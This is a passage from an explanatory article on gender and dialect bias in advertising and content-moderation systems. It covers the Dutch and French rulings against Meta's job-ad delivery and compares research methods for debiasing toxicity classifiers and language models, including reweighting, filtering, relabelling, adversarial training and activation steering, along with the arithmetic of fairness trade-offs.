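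The European cases began with tests by the campaign group Global Witness. In Britain, men made up 96% of the people Facebook showed an advert for mechanics and 75% of those it showed one for pilots. Women made up 95% of those it showed an advert for nursery nurses and 77% of those it showed one for psychologists. The group ran similar tests elsewhere, including in France and the Netherlands. The adverts were real vacancies from the job site Indeed, with gender-neutral pictures and wording, according to *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*, Anadolu Ajansı's October 2026 interview with Berty Bannor of the Dutch women's rights organisation Bureau Clara Wichmann.

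Cost alone can't explain why one advert went almost entirely to men and another almost entirely to women. But Global Witness did not compare employers with similar requirements, so its figures don't separate the effect of learned stereotypes from that of differences in men's and women's training or interest.

The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled against Meta on 18 February 2025 without needing that separation. It decided that the tests had established a presumption of indirect gender discrimination, which Meta failed to rebut, according to Prakken d'Oliveira, the law firm that represented Global Witness and Bureau Clara Wichmann. Indirect discrimination occurs when a seemingly neutral practice puts one group at a disadvantage. The Institute also held that Meta must monitor its advertising algorithm for stereotyping and counteract any it finds.

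This approach avoids the main obstacle to attribution, because the Institute expected Meta, which could examine the model and its training data, to explain the disparity. According to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*, Meta accepted that its algorithm can use data about gender but did not refute the claim that this could promote stereotyping. The Institute could therefore find discrimination without anyone showing which training records caused the model to treat men and women differently.

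On 10 October 2025, France's equality body, the Défenseur des droits, similarly found that Meta's system treats Facebook users differently because of their gender and that this is indirect sex discrimination, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025). NDTV reported that the body recommended that Meta make its delivery of job adverts non-discriminatory and gave the company three months to report what it had done. Meta said it disagreed with the decision and was considering its options.

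## Attempts to remove bias after training

Meta's Variance Reduction System changes an advertiser's bids but not the biased predictions. Researchers have tried many other ways to debias moderation models and language models after the fact, by changing a finished dataset, model or threshold instead of collecting the data differently. This costs less than finding new posts and annotators, and a company can apply it to a system it already runs. Some of these methods have reduced disparities with little loss of accuracy, but the gains are usually partial and sometimes disappear on a second test.

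### Reweighting and filtering the training data

Reweighting changes how much each example counts in training. Suppose annotators labelled 70% of a dataset's AAE tweets toxic, compared with 35% of all tweets. A builder can count each AAE tweet labelled toxic as half a tweet (0.35 ÷ 0.70) and each of the other AAE tweets as 2.17 tweets (0.65 ÷ 0.30). The weighted share of AAE tweets labelled toxic is then also 35%, so dialect alone no longer helps the model predict the label. Adding harmless examples, as Jigsaw's researchers did with Wikipedia passages, has the same aim.

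The invented figures are close to those in the Founta dataset. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Xia, Field and Tsvetkov, 2020) reports that 71% of the African American English (AAE) tweets in that dataset's test portion were labeled toxic. In the Davidson dataset the share was 97%, so a reweighted model would have to learn what harmless AAE looks like from the other 3%.

Filtering removes examples altogether. Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, compared two filters with a method that changes the training procedure. They took 86,000 tweets from the Founta dataset, merged "hateful" and "abusive" into one toxic label, and trained a large version of RoBERTa in several ways:

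- AFLite, a filter, trains many simple classifiers on different parts of the data and throws out tweets that most of them get right. Such tweets probably contain an obvious clue, such as a swear word, that the model would otherwise learn to rely on.
- DataMaps, another filter, records how confident the model is in each tweet's label as training proceeds, and sorts the tweets into easy, ambiguous and hard ones.
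- Debiased training pairs the main model with a small one that sees only the suspect feature, such as the number of swear words or the estimated dialect. The two predict the labels together, so the main model gains less from learning that feature. The researchers then discard the small model.

Both filters kept a third of the tweets, so the researchers also trained a model on a random third for comparison. In the table, F1 combines the share of toxic tweets that a model catches with the share of its flags that are correct, on a scale from 0 to 100. The last two columns are based on 12,000 tweets by people who had stated their race in a survey.

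| Training | F1 | False positive rate, AAE tweets | Black authors' tweets flagged | White authors' tweets flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 92.3 | 16.8% | 12.6% | 7.2% |
| Debiased training (dialect) | 92.3 | 16.1% | 12.6% | 7.5% |
| Random third | 92.2 | 16.7% | 13.2% | 8.3% |
| AFLite | 91.9 | 16.8% | 11.6% | 7.3% |
| DataMaps, hard tweets | 92.6 | 13.7% | 11.7% | 6.4% |
| Corrected labels | 91.6 | 12.7% | 10.6% | 6.9% |

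Training on the hard tweets lowered the false positive rate by 3 points in the dialect comparison and raised F1 slightly, but it widened the gap between Black and white authors. The resulting model flagged Black authors 1.84 times as often as white authors, compared with 1.74 times for the original model. A model trained on a random third of the data had a lower ratio than either, 1.60.

Debiased training cut the false positive rate on tweets containing swear words from 64.7% to 43.7%, but F1 dropped from 92.3 to 85.6. The false positive rate on tweets with neutral identity words, such as "gay" or "Muslim", rose from 10.2% to 14.0%. Training on the hard tweets lowered the rate for identity words to 6.3% but barely changed the rate for swear words.

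A less biased dataset doesn't guarantee a less biased model either. In the easy tweets, swearing and toxic labels went together more closely than in the full dataset, yet the model trained on them wrongly flagged slightly fewer tweets for swearing. All the models did badly on insults without swear words, such as "Cheese is made by french people who smell".

### Correcting the labels

The last row of the table comes from an attempt to repair the labels themselves. Zhou and colleagues assumed that an AAE tweet and its translation into white-aligned English should have the same label. They gave GPT-3, a language model from 2020, four example translations and had it translate AAE tweets from the training data. If a tweet was labelled toxic but a classifier judged its translation harmless, they relabelled the tweet as harmless. This changed 954 of 8,260 toxic labels. Three of the researchers checked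 50 of the changes and on average agreed with 84%.

The false positive rate for African American English (AAE) fell from 16.8% to 12.7%, which would mean about 415 fewer wrong flags per 10,000 harmless AAE tweets. F1 fell by 0.7 points, which may overstate the loss in performance because the test tweets kept their original labels. The model also had the smallest gap between Black and white authors. However, only 9% of the survey's participants were Black. If they wrote a similar share of the 12,000 tweets, the improvement for Black authors amounts to about 22 tweets.

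GPT-3 often removed the swearing along with the dialect, for example by turning "yo ass" into "you" and replacing the n-word with "guy". The method could therefore relabel a tweet as non-toxic even if it used the n-word as an insult. Zhou and colleagues warn against using it on a real platform and recommend recruiting AAE speakers to label the tweets. Relabelling also assumes that each tweet has one right label. Modelling each annotator separately avoids that assumption.

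### Hiding the dialect from the model

A model that can't tell which dialect a post is in can't penalise the dialect. Xia and colleagues tried to build one with adversarial training. An encoder turns each tweet into a list of numbers, the model's internal representation. A classifier uses those numbers to predict whether the tweet is toxic, and an adversary uses them to predict whether it is in AAE. The adversary first learns to recognise AAE. The encoder and classifier then adjust to minimise

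$$\alpha\, L\big(C(H(x)),\,y\big) + (1-\alpha)\, L\big(D(H(x)),\,0.5\big)$$

Here $H$ is the encoder, $C$ the classifier, $D$ the adversary, $x$ a tweet and $y$ its toxicity label, and $L$ measures prediction error. The second term is smallest when the adversary outputs 0.5, which is no better than chance. Training alternates between the two steps, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between detecting toxicity and hiding dialect.

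On the Founta dataset, the share of AAE tweets that the model wrongly called abusive fell from 20.9% to 17.7%, while accuracy fell from 81.2% to 80.3%. The rate also fell, from 16.4% to 14.3%, on 20,000 other AAE tweets that the researchers assumed were harmless. With the Davidson dataset, the rate rose from 38.3% to 42.6%, a difference of only about two tweets because the test data had 49 harmless AAE tweets. But the rate also rose slightly on the 20,000 other tweets, so the method didn't help on that dataset.

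An adversary can also fail to detect information that is still present. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained a network to predict a tweet's mood and used an adversary to hide the writer's race, which they had estimated from dialect. The adversary's accuracy fell to 49%, about chance. But a new classifier of the same design, trained on the finished representation, guessed race correctly 56% of the time, and 59.7% on new tweets. Without adversarial training, the figure was 64.5%, so the method had removed more than half of the advantage over guessing, but not all of it.

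Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, found a similar problem in word embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words. Earlier researchers had defined a word's gender bias as its position along the direction from "she" to "he":

$$\text{bias}(w) = \vec{w}\cdot(\overrightarrow{he}-\overrightarrow{she})$$

One debiasing method removes the gender component from the vector of every word that isn't inherently gendered. This nearly eliminates the measured bias, but most words stay close to the same words as before. In an invented example, each word has two numbers, the first representing gender: "nurse" is (−0.6, 0.8), "receptionist" is (−0.5, 0.7) and "captain" is (0.6, −0.8). Setting the first number to zero makes all three words neutral by this measure, but "nurse" is still close to "receptionist" and far from "captain".

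The researchers took the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words and used an algorithm to sort them into two clusters without gender labels. After debiasing, the clusters still matched the words' original gender bias 92.5% of the time, down from 99.9%. With a second method, which is meant to confine gender to one number during training so that users can drop it, the match was 85.6%. A classifier trained on 1,000 strongly biased words also predicted the original bias of 4,000 others, with 88.9% accuracy after the first method and 96.5% after the second.

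These were the most biased words in the vocabulary, so the results probably exaggerate how much bias remains in ordinary words. Word embeddings of this type are also an old technology. Still, a low score on one measure of bias was poor evidence that the bias was gone, and a model trained on biased labels could learn to use whatever bias remained.

### Detoxified language models

Developers use similar methods to make language models write less toxic text. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, tested four on GPT-2: training the model further on harmless comments, using a classifier to steer its internal state as it generated text, adjusting its word probabilities with a second model (a method called GeDi), and keeping the least toxic of ten generated replies.

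They measured the damage by perplexity, which is high when a model finds a text hard to predict:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln P(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 50 means that the model was as uncertain as if it had chosen each word from 50 equally likely ones. Steering with a classifier multiplied the perplexity of harmless tweets by 2.1 if they were white-aligned and by 4.3 if they mentioned minority identities. GPT-2's perplexity was already about three times as high on tweets in African American English as on white-aligned versions of the same tweets. GeDi raised that ratio to almost 400 at the strongest setting tested.

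Such an extreme setting is weak evidence about ordinary use, but crowd workers who compared continuations of 50 prompts in each dialect also found that detoxification harmed fluency, style and relevance more for AAE. Xu and colleagues blame the toxicity labels, since all four methods relied on the same labelled comments. They did not repeat the experiment with corrected labels, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

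Welbl and colleagues found the same pattern in the models they trained on filtered web text. The unfiltered model predicted text about actors and actresses equally well. Filtering made predictions worse for both, but more so for actresses. It also made predictions worse for African American English than for white-aligned English, relative to the unfiltered model. The model trained with the strictest filter was roughly as good at predicting text as an unfiltered model a third of its size.

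Toxicity fell for both dialects, however. People rated 100 continuations for each model and dialect. On a scale of 0 to 1, the average toxicity rating fell from 0.11 to 0.02 for AAE prompts and from 0.10 to 0.04 for white-aligned ones. Perspective still gave higher scores to the continuations of AAE prompts, a difference that didn't appear in the human ratings.

Welbl and colleagues also show that a perplexity test can miss a severe bias. A filter that lets through at least a share $\varepsilon$ of a model's $n$-word texts can raise the logarithm of perplexity by at most $-\ln(\varepsilon)/n$. If it lets through at least 1% of 100-word texts, this limit is 0.046, so perplexity rises by less than 5%, even if the filter blocks nearly everything about one group.

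### Newer filters and models

GPT-2 and the DeepMind models are very small by today's standards, but newer filters can have similar faults. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 automated filters for pretraining data. Thirteen gave lower scores to AAE texts than to white-aligned ones, so those filters were more likely to remove the AAE texts.

The evidence is weaker than that count suggests. The researchers identified AAE with a dialect estimator that Su Lin Blodgett's team built from tweets. When AAE speakers read web texts that the estimator had classified as AAE, they found features of the dialect in only 45% of those with the lowest confidence scores and 23% of those with the highest. Many of the others were lists of search terms or musicians' names, which a filter should probably remove. Annotators also judged more than a quarter of the genuine AAE texts in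 C4, a widely used web collection, inappropriate for a model to imitate.

*What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) avoided the dialect estimator by counting mentions of real people with known genders and origins. The word list used for C4 removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of those of Western men, while a classifier trained on Jigsaw data removed 0.9% and 0.3%, respectively. Pornographic actors were the largest group among the Western women removed, so some of the gap reflects what the filters were meant to exclude. The toxicity classifiers removed less than 1% of mentions in every group, far less than the strictest filter removed in the DeepMind experiment.

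Reducing a model's toxicity after training may do less harm than filtering toxic text out of its training data. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) pretrained versions of Olmo-1B, a small open model, on different proportions of toxic text. More toxic text made the untreated models more toxic, but it also separated toxicity more cleanly from other concepts in their internal representations. Detoxification then worked better for the same loss of general ability. The paper reports the trade-off between toxicity and general ability, so it leaves open whether text in African American English would also be treated better.

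*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) describes the most promising recent correction for dialect bias, activation steering, which changes a model's internal state while it runs. The researchers used another language model to translate AAE tweets into mainstream English. For 7,000 pairs, they recorded the model's internal state for each version and averaged the differences, which gave a direction from mainstream English towards AAE in each layer.

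To find the layers that mattered, they scrambled the model's representation of AAE features, then restored the original state one layer at a time. They chose the four layers where restoring it did most to make the model continue in AAE. When the model runs, they add the direction to its state in those layers:

$$h'_l = h_l + \beta\, w_l\, \hat{v}_l$$

In this formula, $h_l$ is the state in layer $l$, $\hat{v}_l$ is the direction, $w_l$ is larger for more important layers, and $\beta$ sets the overall strength. This method shifts the model's state towards AAE, whereas adversarial training is meant to erase the difference between dialects.

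The researchers tested six open models of 14 to 70 billion parameters. After an AAE opening, the models chose an AAE continuation over a mainstream one in 50% to 66% of cases, an increase of 18 to 24 percentage points. They also gave both versions of a tweet the same sentiment label more often, by 4 to 14 points. Choices after a mainstream opening changed by no more than 3 points, and scores on general knowledge and mathematics tests by no more than 2.5. The main drawback was a 19% rise in Phi-3's perplexity on mainstream English, compared with less than 5% for the other models.

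Three AAE speakers on the research team, who didn't know which text was which, judged the steered continuation a better match for the dialect in 73% of comparisons and the original in 10%. None of these tests involved moderation, though. A model could also give both versions of a tweet the same wrong label, and one that treats AAE as normal might still label a harmless swear word in it as abuse.

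### Separate thresholds

A platform can leave the model unchanged and use a different threshold for one group. Suppose that at a threshold of 0.70 a model catches 80% of violations in both dialects, but wrongly flags 5% of harmless posts in mainstream English and 10% of those in AAE. Raising the threshold for AAE to 0.80 might bring its false positive rate down to 5%, but the model might then catch only 65% of violations in AAE. AAE speakers would lose fewer harmless posts and probably see more abuse.

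Setting a separate decision threshold for each group is the easiest correction because it doesn't require retraining the model. But the platform must decide which group each post belongs to, and it openly holds the groups to different standards.

### Why no correction satisfies every definition of fairness

Even with perfect labels and full knowledge of who wrote what, a platform would have to choose between definitions of fairness. Precision is the share of a model's flags that are correct, and recall is the share of violations that it catches. For a group that writes $N$ posts with base rate $p$, a model with recall $r$ catches $rpN$ violations. If its precision is $v$, it also makes $rpN(1-v)/v$ wrong flags. Dividing these by the $(1-p)N$ harmless posts gives the false positive rate:

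$$\text{FPR} = r \cdot \frac{1-v}{v} \cdot \frac{p}{1-p}$$

If a model has 80% precision and 80% recall for every group, its false positive rate for a group is $0.2\,p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the base rate, the share of the group's posts that are harmful. That rate is 2.2% for a group with a base rate of 10% and 5.0% for one with a base rate of 20%. In 1,000 posts from each group, the model wrongly flags 20 of the first group's 900 harmless posts and 40 of the second group's 800. A model with equal precision and recall across groups must therefore have unequal false positive rates, unless the base rates are equal or it makes no wrong flags.

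If the platform keeps the results for group A, with its base rate of 10%, it has these options for group B:

| What group B shares with group A | Precision | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision and recall | 80% | 80% | 5.0% |
| Recall and false positive rate | 90% | 80% | 2.2% |
| Precision and false positive rate | 80% | 36% | 2.2% |

With the first option, a harmless post from group B is more than twice as likely to be removed as one from group A. Xia and colleagues use a definition of fairness under which this difference indicates discrimination. The second option needs a model that separates abuse from harmless posts better in group B than in group A. Without one, the platform could let group A's false positive rate rise to 5.0%, but then only 64% of flags on group A's posts would be correct. The third option leaves nearly two thirds of group B's violations online,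 which may be the worst outcome for the people those violations target.

If group membership is perfectly hidden from a model, it must flag the same share of posts in each group. Suppose 10% of posts in group A and 20% in group B break the rules. A model that flagged 10% of posts in both groups could catch every violation in group A but at most half of those in group B. Someone who writes harmless posts, someone who receives abuse and a moderator who has to trust the flags could each reasonably prefer a different option, and arithmetic can't settle which one to choose.

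### When the test labels or group data are wrong

Biased labels can create a false difference in base rates, which can make a good correction look bad. Suppose 100 of group B's labeled violations are harmless posts that annotators misread, so the group's true base rate is also 10%. The model flags 80 of the 100 real violations, 80 of the 100 misread posts and 40 other harmless posts. Its actual false positive rate for the group is therefore 13.3%, not the 5.0% calculated from the labels.

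If a correction stopped the model from flagging those 80 misread posts, the true false positive rate would fall to 4.4%. But measured against the old labels, recall would drop from 80% to 40% and precision from 80% to 67%, so a company that relied on this test would reject the correction. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that biased test labels make their own F1 scores less reliable. Before comparing corrections, a platform therefore needs at least a small test set that people who know the dialect have labelled carefully.

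Platforms also often lack data on who belongs to which group. They can estimate dialect from the text, but a poor estimate misdirects the correction. If only 300 of the 1,000 posts that an estimator marks as AAE really are AAE, a more lenient threshold for those 1,000 mostly benefits posts that aren't, while AAE posts that the estimator missed get no help. The estimator may well do better on tweets, which it was trained on, than on the web pages that Deas and colleagues checked. Activation steering doesn't need a dialect estimate while the model runs, because it makes the same change for every input. But it needs access to the model's internal state, so outsiders can't apply it to a closed moderation service.
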